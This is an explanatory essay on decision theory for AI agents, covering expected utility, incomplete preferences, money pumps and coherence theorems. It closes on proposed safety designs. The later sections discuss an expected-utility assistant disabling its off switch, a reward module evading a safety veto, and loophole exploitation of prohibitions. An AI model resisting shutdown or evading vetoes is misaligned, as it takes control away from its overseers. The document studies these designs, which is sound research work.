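# Decision procedures for AI agents beyond expected-utility maximisation, and how far their choices can be verified

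## Expected utility and what deliberation could add

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will bring about. An agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a firm, or software that books travel for someone. According to the theory, the agent should average the values of each act's possible results, weighting each by its probability, and choose the act with the highest average. Economists have built much of their discipline on this rule, and AI researchers use it both to design decision-making systems and to reason about how very capable ones would behave.

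Expected-utility maximisation requires a probability for each outcome and a measure of how much the agent prefers it, but does not specify where those numbers come from. It takes as settled what the agent's goals are, how two unlike goods compare, and which considerations count as reasons. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore asked whether an agent could choose better by reasoning about these questions.

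### The formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, works with three ingredients. Acts are the things that the decision-maker can do. States are facts outside its control that affect the result, such as the weather. Outcomes are the results that matter to it in themselves. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how likely an outcome is if the agent performs a given act. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents the agent's preferences. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

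$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

or in words: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act, and add up the products.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to get her to a meeting in another city. The train has a 0.9 chance of arriving early (utility 8) and a 0.1 chance of being cancelled and leaving her stranded (utility 0), so its expected utility is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. The bus is slow but certain, with utility 7, so the assistant books the train. If the chance of an early arrival fell below 0.875, the bus would have the higher expected utility.

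The gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. If the bus's utility rose from 7 to 7.5, the outcomes would stay in the same order (early arrival, bus, stranded), but the bus would beat the train. Only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives the train an expected utility of 77 and the bus 75, so the agent would still book the train.

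Decision theorists disagree about how to read "the probability of *o* given *a*". Evidential decision theorists use ordinary conditional probability, so an act can be rated higher merely because it is evidence for a good outcome. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The difference matters only in unusual cases where the choice itself is evidence about the state of the world. It doesn't matter when booking a train ticket, for example, because booking is not evidence about whether the train will run.

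### Four axioms and a theorem

The numbers 8, 7 and 0 look made up. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how an agent's preferences could supply them. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each: the train is a lottery with two outcomes, the bus a lottery with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in a companion entry on the rivals to expected utility, gives their four axioms, which in plain words come to this:

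- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as a taxi, then it likes the train at least as much as the taxi.
- Continuity: if the bus ranks between arriving early and being stranded, then some gamble between those two extremes is exactly as good as the bus.
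- Independence: adding the same chance of the same third thing to both options does not change the preference between them. An agent that prefers the train to the bus still prefers it when a coin toss might cancel the whole trip either way.

Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. If we assign utility 8 to an early arrival and 0 to being stranded, we can ask the traveller what chance of an early arrival would make a gamble between the two exactly as good as the bus. If she answers 0.875, the bus has utility 0.875 × 8 = 7.

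Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

That result concerns representation and does not by itself establish that anyone ought to maximise anything. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility sets out the fuller argument in three premises: the axioms are requirements of rationality; anyone who obeys them can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser; and anyone who can be represented this way really has those probabilities and utilities. Only the second premise is a mathematical result. Several philosophers reject the third because the same preferences also fit a representation on which the agent's degrees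 of belief break the laws of probability and the agent fails to maximise expected utility. Defending the third premise therefore requires a reason to prefer the first representation. The first premise needs separate support, and the most famous argument for it uses money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with inconsistent preferences worse off for certain.

### A description, a standard or a procedure

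People use the term "expected-utility maximiser" in at least three ways. As a description, it means that an agent's preferences are consistent enough for some utility function to fit them. As a standard, it means that the agent chose the act with the highest expected utility, by whatever method. As a procedure, it means that the agent listed its options, estimated probabilities, calculated each option's expected utility and picked the highest. An assistant that always books the train out of habit might fit the description and meet the standard without calculating anything.

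*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, is firm that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose and leaves the inner workings open. It adds a neat argument that calculating can even violate the principle. Give an agent three options: turn left, turn right, or sit down, work out which turn is better and then take it. If the agent's beliefs and desires already fix the answer, the third option leads to the same turn as the better of the other two, minus the time and effort of the sum. So the standard favours turning without calculating. (For an agent that does not yet know what its own beliefs imply, thinking may well repay its cost.)

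Many arguments about expected utility go wrong by confusing these readings. Nobody walking to the shop could evaluate the millions of things they might do at each step, but this familiar complaint counts only against the procedure. Experiments that show people breaking the axioms refute expected utility as a description of human choice, but leave open whether people ought to choose that way. People also make this mistake in the theory's favour. LessWrong's *expected utility*, a reference page on a forum about rationality, presents the theorem as a statement of what a rational agent "ought" to prefer, which turns a representation result into a norm. In *Expected utility agent*, Yudkowsky and alexei first define such an agent by its procedure, as one that weighs its actions by their average score. They then say that, by well-known theorems, any agent that cannot be "viewed as" one risks trouble,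 which is a claim about how the agent can be described.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar shift in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values. The representation theorems start from preferences and construct a utility function that summarises them, but machine-learning researchers often treat the function as what generates the preferences.

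The difference shows up in experiments on language models, the text-generating systems behind most current AI assistants. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that these models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training. As a description, this holds up rather well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices, and these rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit.

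They then tested whether the ranking affected anything else. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the piece won. The model ranked that outcome high in one version and low in the other. Other language models, judging blind, preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Work written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the test could detect differences in quality. Prizes that funded plainly harmful causes did lower the quality of the work, so it is hard to maintain that the models ignored the fictional sponsor altogether. A utility function can predict an agent's answers to one kind of question without visibly affecting how hard the agent works.

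Even describing preferences with a utility function can fail, including on the kind of task a travel assistant does. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a written account of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms: the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as another. If the person would pay up to $300 for one room and $250 for another, and both cost $200, then raising the price of the better room by $50 should make them equally attractive. The models' answers were persistently inconsistent, especially between the two kinds of question, and averaging over repeated calls did not remove the inconsistency. The test assumes that an offer's utility is the item's value minus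 its price, so a function that treated money less simply might fit somewhat better. It also concerns a model's estimates of someone else's preferences. Still, if software turns such estimates into a single utility function and maximises it, its recommendations will depend on how it phrased the question.

### Incomplete preferences

Of the four axioms, completeness leaves the least room for deliberation, because it requires the agent to have already ranked every pair of options. Yet people often seem to have no such ranking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. A traveller who prefers neither may be indifferent between them, or she may lack a preference altogether.

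The small-improvement test separates the two. Let A be the Lisbon trip, B the Barcelona trip, and A+ the Lisbon trip with €10 off the fare. She prefers A+ to A, since it is the same holiday for less money. If A and B were equal for her, she would also prefer A+ to B. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not equal. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences. For example, if A and B each have a utility of 6 and A+ has a utility of 6.1, the numbers imply a preference for A+ over B that she does not have.

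An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Moral philosophers usually make the parallel claim about value, calling two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. A hard choice is a choice between incommensurable options, so it need not be an important one. As Wang says, a coin toss seems a perfectly good way to pick a holiday. It seems a poor way for the student Jean-Paul Sartre described to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother.

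One can preserve completeness by stipulating that every absence of preference counts as indifference, but then transitivity fails. The traveller is now indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, yet she prefers A+ to A, so her preferences cannot satisfy both axioms.

Epistemicists have a more serious reply. They hold that one trip is better for her or the two are exactly equal, but she has not been able to work out which. They think €10 makes no difference because it is small compared with her uncertainty, and that she could assign probabilities to the possible rankings and go on maximising expected utility. The small-improvement test cannot exclude this, because someone who was merely unsure would respond in the same way. Wang disagrees with the epistemicists but does not argue the point. Earlier in the paper, Wang distinguishes hard choices from those that merely lack information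 by saying that the student's choice would stay hard even if he could foresee exactly what each course would lead to. That sets aside uncertainty about consequences, but an epistemicist can appeal to uncertainty about value, which perfect foresight would not remove. The test is therefore not proof, but it does show that "no preference" and "indifferent" are different answers, and that a single score per option cannot record the difference.

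Her bookings would not show the difference either. She has to go somewhere, and a ticket to Lisbon looks the same whether she preferred Lisbon, was indifferent, or had no preference and just picked.

### Ends, means and what counts as a better choice

An end is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and a means is something it does or obtains to achieve an end. For the traveller, the ticket is a means, and the meeting may be one too if she attends only to keep her job. Expected utility theory assesses means against ends that the utility function already contains, and its only requirement for that function is consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the questions of which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) considers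 the theory essentially correct for agents in what he calls "opinionated equilibrium", who have reached a judgement on everything relevant to the decision and thought through what those judgements imply. He thinks people are rarely in that condition.

Deliberation is reasoning that an agent does before it chooses and that can change the choice. Expected-utility theory can easily account for some deliberation, such as checking whether there is a strike on Friday, which changes a probability. Other deliberation produces the preferences that the theory needs as input. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as comfort or beauty, then combines those evaluations into an overall ordering as far as she can, and then decides using that ordering, which may still have gaps. The expected-utility formula applies at the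 third stage, and only if the ordering has no gaps. When an agent's stated probabilities, utilities and rules do not determine its choice, whatever else determines it is added judgement.

Whether such deliberation improves a choice depends on what one measures the choice against, and there are three candidates.

By the most conservative standard, deliberation improves the choice if the resulting act serves the agent's original ends better than the act the agent would otherwise have chosen. For an assistant, those are the ends in the traveller's instructions. This standard is still ambiguous, because an act can serve the ends given what the agent believes without serving them given the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes the tonic with petrol, having mistaken it for gin. Her act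 fits her beliefs and desires, but it will not get her a gin and tonic.

The agent's revised ends are those it holds after deliberating. People judge many of their own choices by their revised ends, as when they are glad to have taken up something they did not want beforehand. But this test is too easy to pass, because an agent can always pass it by adopting whatever end its favoured act happens to serve. Judging by the agent's original ends is too strict. An act chosen for the sake of new ends can at best tie with the act that serves the old ones best, so a change of ends can never beat sound reasoning about means.

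The remaining candidate is a standard independent of both sets of ends. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality contrasts theories that derive what an agent ought to do from its desires with theories that derive it from what is valuable regardless of those desires. Its example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. Pressing the button is coherent, and a desire-based theory implies that he ought to press it, while a value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not to. For AI systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on norms suited to a system's social role, such as that of a good assistant. An independent standard makes it possible to judge impartially whether a change of ends is a gain or a loss, which neither set of the agent's own ends allows, but somebody has to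 supply the standard and defend it.

The three standards can disagree over a single booking. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest way to Barcelona on Friday. The bus costs €40 and takes 20 hours; the flight costs €90 and takes two. While comparing them, the assistant replaces its original end, the lowest fare, with a new one, more time in the city, and books the flight. The flight is €50 worse by the original end but better by the revised one. By an independent standard, such as what would do the traveller most good, the better choice depends on whether she is shorter of money or of time. But if she asked for the cheapest fare only because she wanted a good weekend on a small budget, cheapness was a means all along. In that case the assistant has worked out what her end required rather than changed it, and the flight may be the better choice even by her original end.

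## Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

A well-known argument in AI safety is that highly capable agents will behave as expected-utility maximisers. On this view, an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, and highly capable agents will not make such trades. If this is right, little room remains for other ways of deliberating. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it.

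### The exploitation argument

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises and names them:

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms behind expected utility, there is a series of trades that leads an agent who violates it to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least roughly matches people across most intellectual work, will not be open to such trades.
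- Informativeness: if we know that such a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility, we can make useful predictions about what it will do.

Exploitability and Avoidance, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, imply that these systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. Informativeness is the further claim that this conclusion is useful. Bales thinks Exploitability, Avoidance and Informativeness are all false.

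These trades are money pumps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. Her preferences form a cycle. The dean charges her $20 a swap, and after three swaps she has her original offer back and is $60 poorer.

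Someone who foresaw the whole scheme would stop partway through. Gustafsson accepts that a loss which depends on the victim's ignorance proves nothing about her preferences, so he moves the payment to the start. The dean first offers to settle on the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she refuses everything, she keeps the full professorship for free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that at the last step she would take the assistant post, since she prefers it to the full professorship. The middle step is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. That makes the first step a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so she pays the $20. Her foresight leads her to pay for a post she could have kept for free.

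Nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity, the axiom that a small enough risk of something terrible can be worth taking. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second bar. She will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of death, and the same to remove a risk of 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent, and so on without end. That may be odd, but each penny buys a real reduction in risk, and she never suffers a certain loss. Gustafsson concedes that this is not quite a money pump, but he still thinks a rational agent would not pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in its prospects.

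Bales sees no reason why a capable AI would avoid behaving like this. A system that counted suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many, and would then accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. Such a system need not be easy to exploit. If a stranger offered it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 was more likely to produce infinite value elsewhere. Someone who wants to keep the exploitation argument can drop continuity, which gives a model that predicts less, or adopt it as a simplifying assumption. Bales thinks the second option is worth taking seriously, but the exploitation argument would then no longer be the justification for continuity.

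### Incomplete preferences and past offers

The dispute over completeness bears more directly on deliberation, because incomplete preferences can leave an agent's choice open. The traveller described earlier has no preference between a trip to Lisbon (A) and one to Barcelona (B), and still has none when the Lisbon trip comes with €10 off (A+). If she holds A+ and someone offers her B for it, she may accept, since she prefers neither. If he then offers her A for B, she may accept again. She has then swapped A+ for A and is €10 worse off, even though she knew about both offers from the start.

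She could have declined either swap without acting against any preference. A would-be exploiter might also have merely traded a Barcelona trip for a Lisbon one, which may not be what he wanted.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, which removes even the possibility of loss. The traveller has given up A+, so she refuses A and keeps B. Thornley also argues that this policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. The policy could require that only by forbidding an option that she prefers to every option it still allows. She likes the forbidden option less than something she turned down, so by transitivity she likes the allowed options less than that too. Everything on offer would then be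 worse than what she gave up, and an agent with foresight would not have given it up.

If she cannot foresee her later options, the policy can forbid all of them. This happens if she trades A+ for B, the airline cancels the Barcelona flight, and she must then choose between A and a weekend at home, which she likes even less. Thornley replies that any loss in such cases is due to her ignorance and does not reveal a defect in her preferences. That is a fair defence of the preferences, but an assistant that books travel rarely knows what it will be offered next, so a workable version of the policy would need some exception for surprises.

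Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme meant to force the agent to lose. In a version adapted to the traveller, she starts with the Lisbon trip and receives up to four offers. The offers end if she accepts one, and if she refuses all four, she keeps the Lisbon trip for free.

1. Keep the Lisbon trip and pay €1.
2. Keep the Lisbon trip and pay €2.
3. Take the Barcelona trip for free.
4. Take the Barcelona trip and pay €1.

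No sum this small gives her a preference between the cities, so at offer 4 she might go either way. At offer 3, refusing could leave her with the Barcelona trip less €1 and could not lead to anything she prefers to a free Barcelona trip, so the cautious choice is to accept. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between Lisbon less €2 and a free Barcelona trip, and again might go either way. At offer 1, then, refusing could cost her €2 and could not lead to anything she prefers to Lisbon less €1, so the cautious choice is to pay €1 for a trip she could have kept for free.

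Thornley's policy also defeats this scheme. If she has refused to pay €1 for Lisbon, she will not pay €2 for it, and if she has refused Barcelona for free, she will not pay €1 for it. Whatever she does after the first refusal, she ends up with one of the two trips for free, so caution no longer gives her a reason to pay at the start.

Gustafsson objects to letting the past count in this way. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. When the traveller reaches offer 4, the free Barcelona trip is gone, so on this principle her earlier chance to take it is irrelevant. She does not prefer the Lisbon trip to Barcelona less €1, so on his view she may take the latter. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how an agent might hold itself to a plan. The mildest, on which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers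 to do otherwise, resembles Thornley's policy. He grants that his argument would be blocked if rationality required agents to follow plans in this way, but he can find nothing irrational about abandoning a plan when one does not prefer to continue.

This answers a question about rationality better than it answers one about what AI systems will do. If we want to predict whether a capable system must have complete preferences, we need to know whether it can keep to a plan, not whether breaking the plan would be irrational. Software can certainly store the offers it has refused. The drawback is that its choices then depend on its history. Two assistants with the same preferences, facing the same pair of trips, may have to choose differently because they turned down different offers earlier. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed as a basis for predicting behaviour,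 but he doesn't pursue the point.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule for choosing between whole plans under which an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A critic in the discussion of the article objected that an agent which lets its past choices bind it in this way will, once it has settled on a plan, act as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered with a case like the traveller's. Offered A, A+ and B, she may take B today, and if offered the same three tomorrow, she may take A+. A strict preference for B over A+ would rule that out. Indifference between them does not fit either, since she would then have to prefer B to A, which she does not. This shows that a single choice does not complete her preferences. It is less clear that it helps an observer who only ever sees her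 carry out one long plan, which was the critic's concern.

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent who cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links axioms to a utility function and does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it deals with dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

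Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a short theorem about an agent that can state, for any two situations, how much it would pay to move from one to the other. If nobody can pump money out of such an agent, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah had already noted that an agent with a price for every pair has complete preferences by construction. In the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake by leaving out the completeness assumption.

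Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so without it only the ban on cyclic preferences remains secure. Some decision theorists think rationality requires roughly that much and no more. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rational preferences need be neither complete nor transitive, as long as they satisfy Suzumura consistency. This condition says that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last cannot be better than the first.

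### Whether competence removes exploitability

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, we would still need to show that capable systems will be immune to money pumps. The case for this claim, Avoidance, is that developers will work hard to make AI competent and will drop less capable systems, and that AI will help improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should remove that weakness.

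Bales doubts that competition will remove such violations entirely. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote, presumably because rivals seldom manage to exploit the cycle or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk. Bales describes this argument as handwaving, and it is only suggestive, since a board is not a single mind and its members can notice the cycle. But it shows that a violation of transitivity can persist under strong competition.

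His main argument is that developers might do more good by making a system harder to deceive than by making its preferences perfectly consistent. An exploitable preference does harm only if someone learns of it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Removing it also gives less protection than one might expect, because most exploitation in real life works by other means. A fraudster, for example, can exploit a victim who has no circular preferences by getting her to believe something false. Exact maximisation is also computationally intractable once an agent describes the world in enough detail, though the agent can approximate it or use a cruder description.

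A system might even have its own reasons not to correct a violation of transitivity. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training a successor. To give the successor transitive preferences, it must change one of these, say by having the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then spend resources to get A instead of C, which the first AI considers a change for the worse.

Bales thinks the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits, and replaces Avoidance with a weaker claim. On this view, the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often encounter and where someone might really exploit them. This seems about right. It gives us reason to expect that a travel assistant which buys thousands of tickets a day will have fairly consistent preferences over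 fares, but tells us much less about choices it has never faced.

Saying that an agent maximises expected utility is uninformative for a different reason, which is that every behaviour fits some utility function. To predict what a system will do, one has to assume something about its utility function. For instance, an AI that gained one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, would plausibly want to survive and acquire resources in order to win more games. But that prediction depends mostly on the assumption that its goal is so open-ended. Bales therefore suggests that an advanced AI's goals may matter more than whether it fits the formalism, and recommends using expected utility alongside other models, such as game theory and looser notions of goal-directedness.

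### Standards tied to a system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on these criticisms to argue against expected utility as a norm for AI. They consider it unnecessary for rational agency, because agents can avoid exploitation without it, and insufficient, because it does not address which preferences an agent ought to have or how reasons shape them.

They also point out that developers can build tools whose preferences are only locally coherent, without aiming for a single ordering of everything. A booking assistant might rank the flights for any given trip consistently by price and duration, but have no preference between booking that trip and being switched off. No single utility function represents such an agent, and for most purposes the agent doesn't need one.

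Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers use the negotiated norms mentioned earlier instead of preferences. These norms vary with a system's social role. A tool with a narrow task should meet criteria specific to that task. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, because a user's preferences change over time and conflict across settings. An assistant that steered the traveller to a more expensive flight because the airline paid it a commission would fall short of that ideal, even if she never found out and was happy with her seat.

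Such norms rule out the hidden commission but do not settle whether she should go to Lisbon or Barcelona. They also leave room for expected utility as a method. Once people had agreed on a role, a developer could assign high utility to fulfilling it and have the system maximise expected utility. The objection that expected utility is insufficient therefore counts against treating it as the whole of rational agency, and much less against using it to carry out a standard that comes from elsewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their arguments as brief and as the start of a research agenda.

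### Agents that do not care when they are shut down

Some researchers want AI systems to violate an axiom deliberately, to make them safer. An AI with almost any goal can usually achieve more of it by running for longer, which gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. To address this, Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole working life up to shutdown. A booking assistant trained this way would prefer making ten bookings before a shutdown at night to making nine, but it would have no preference between any trajectory that ended at noon and any that ended at night. Its preferences are incomplete by design, and no improvement to one of those two trajectories, however large, would make the assistant prefer it to the other.

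Suppose the assistant can either leave its off switch alone or spend some time disabling it, which costs it one booking.

| | Bookings if shut down at noon | Bookings if shut down at night | Chance of lasting until night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

An assistant that maximised expected bookings would disable the switch, because it would expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 bookings if it did and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 if it didn't. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Disabling the switch gives it one booking fewer whether it stops at noon or at night, so it leaves the switch alone. This holds even if the agent's goal is a bad one, such as filling the world with paperclips, because it would still have no reason to give up paperclips for a later shutdown.

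A lack of preference is not enough to secure this result. In Thornley's technical sense, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random, and an agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be alarming. He therefore adds further conditions and proves that an agent meeting them all will maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths, as if it were certain that it could not affect when it will be shut down. Petersen's critic raised a related fear, that the agent might settle on a plan that included tampering with the switch and then stick to it. Petersen agreed that gaps in the agent's preferences would not prevent this and that the additional conditions have to do so.

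Such an agent need not complete its preferences to avoid money pumps, because it can protect itself by keeping to a plan. Whether developers can train the design into a powerful system is an empirical question. Thornley and his colleagues have tried it on simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. They lowered the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and report that this worked. The result is encouraging, but these agents are far simpler than one that understands what its off switch is for.

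### Agents with absolute prohibitions

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes systems that refuse certain acts no matter how much good they would do. His main reason is that an AI's conclusions may be wrong. If a system concludes that killing millions of people would be for the best, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found something we would want it to do. A prohibition protects us even if we don't know what went wrong.

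In the simplest version, an agent compares acts by how seriously it expects each to breach its duties, and considers other value only to break ties. This agent violates continuity, just as the person who will not risk death for a candy bar does. The rule is also hard to apply in practice. Driving to the supermarket carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, so if every such chance takes priority over groceries, the agent can never drive. But if the prohibition covers only acts certain to kill, the agent is allowed to take a 99 per cent risk of killing someone.

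Barrington's solution is to have the agent round the expected breach to the nearest multiple of a chosen amount. Say that one killing counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest tenth. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one pedestrian rounds to zero, so the agent may drive if the trip is worth it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 1,000 and stays forbidden. An agent that ignored all small probabilities would treat these two risks alike.

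Rounding violates independence, the axiom that adding the same chance of something else to both options should not change which one is preferred. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody's life is at stake. Ronnie would have a duty not to shoot if he knew that the first chamber was loaded, and no reason to shoot if he knew that it was not. But while he does not know, the 1 per cent risk of killing her is rounded to zero, so he should shoot for the chance of saving many lives.

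Barrington finds this acceptable from an absolutist's point of view, since the duty applies only above a certain level of risk. But it is awkward for an agent that deliberates. If Ronnie could check the chamber with no effort or delay, he would end up not shooting, whatever he found, and would lose the chance of saving those people, so by his own rule he should not look.

Small risks also add up. A hundred acts that each carry a 1 per cent risk of killing someone all pass the test when judged separately, but together they can be expected to kill one person. Barrington suggests that the agent should round more finely once it has taken some risk. His rule therefore requires the agent to remember its past choices, as Thornley's policy does.

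Barrington argues that a capable system need not drift back towards maximising, even though its prohibitions make it forgo value. The expectation that it will assumes that training rewards only outcomes. Developers could instead punish excessive risk even when the outcome is good. If a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient, the system would lose reward for prescribing it even to a patient who recovered. Alternatively, developers could train one module to seek reward and another to veto its unacceptable proposals, so that the first learns that forbidden acts earn no reward.

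These methods remove the reward for breaking the rule openly. They are less convincing against evasion, because a module that gains whenever its proposals get past a veto has a reason to find harmful acts that the vetoing module fails to recognise. Barrington acknowledges that an AI forbidden to kill might exploit a loophole by making people so miserable that they killed themselves. Bales's point about successors does not help much here, because it applies to an agent that cares about outcomes regardless of who causes them. An agent whose only duty is not to kill anyone itself might not object to building a successor that does.

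### What avoiding exploitation leaves open

The exploitation argument does not show that every capable agent must maximise expected utility. An agent with incomplete preferences can use its memory of what it has turned down to avoid ever suffering a sure loss. But avoiding sure losses is a low standard, which expected-utility maximisers also meet. The traveller could follow Thornley's policy, settle every choice between cities by tossing a coin, and still go every time to the city she would have enjoyed less.

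The two safety designs also don't show that an agent chooses better by its own standard when it departs from expected-utility maximisation. Thornley's booking assistant gives up 2.2 expected bookings by leaving its switch alone, and Barrington's agent passes up good outcomes whenever a prohibition applies. The benefits count by an independent standard, since people can switch off the first agent and the second does not kill them. Both agents also follow rules that their designers fixed in advance, and neither reconsiders its ends. The claim that an agent chooses better by deliberating about its ends, or about values it cannot rank, needs a separate argument that identifies what the deliberation improves and by which standard.

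## Deciding how long to think

An agent can decide how long to think before it acts. Thinking takes time and sometimes money, and while a travel assistant compares hotels, another guest may take the last room. The assistant can therefore treat further thinking as one of its options and consider, before it picks a hotel, whether more thought is worth the time and expense. This is a small addition to expected-utility maximisation, since the agent keeps both its utility function and its rule for choosing.

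### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the expected value of the choice the agent will make afterwards, minus the value of the choice it would make now, minus the value lost by spending time and resources on the computation.

Suppose the assistant is choosing between two hotels. Hotel A is worth 10 to the traveller. Hotel B looks worth 9, but the assistant has not yet worked out how B's location fits her meetings. Working that out will show that B is worth either 14 or 4, with equal chance. If the assistant chooses now, it books A and gets 10. If it thinks first, half the time it will find that B is worth 14 and book B, and half the time it will find that B is worth 4 and book A. The expected value of thinking first is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, before subtracting any loss from the thinking itself. Thinking first is therefore better if that loss is less than 2.

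All of this gain comes from the case where thinking changes the choice. If thinking could only show that B is worth 9.5 or 8.5, the assistant would book A either way, and thinking about B would be wasted effort. If B might be worth 19 or −1, its average would still be 9, but thinking would be worth up to 4.5.

Thinking of this kind can be worthwhile only for an agent that does not yet know everything its own beliefs imply. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives an example. Someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already know, but you are unlikely to find it in time. To estimate the value of thinking, such an agent still needs sensible probabilities for what the thinking would reveal. The 14 and the 4 are estimates of that kind, and a real assistant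 would have to base them on something, such as its record on earlier bookings.

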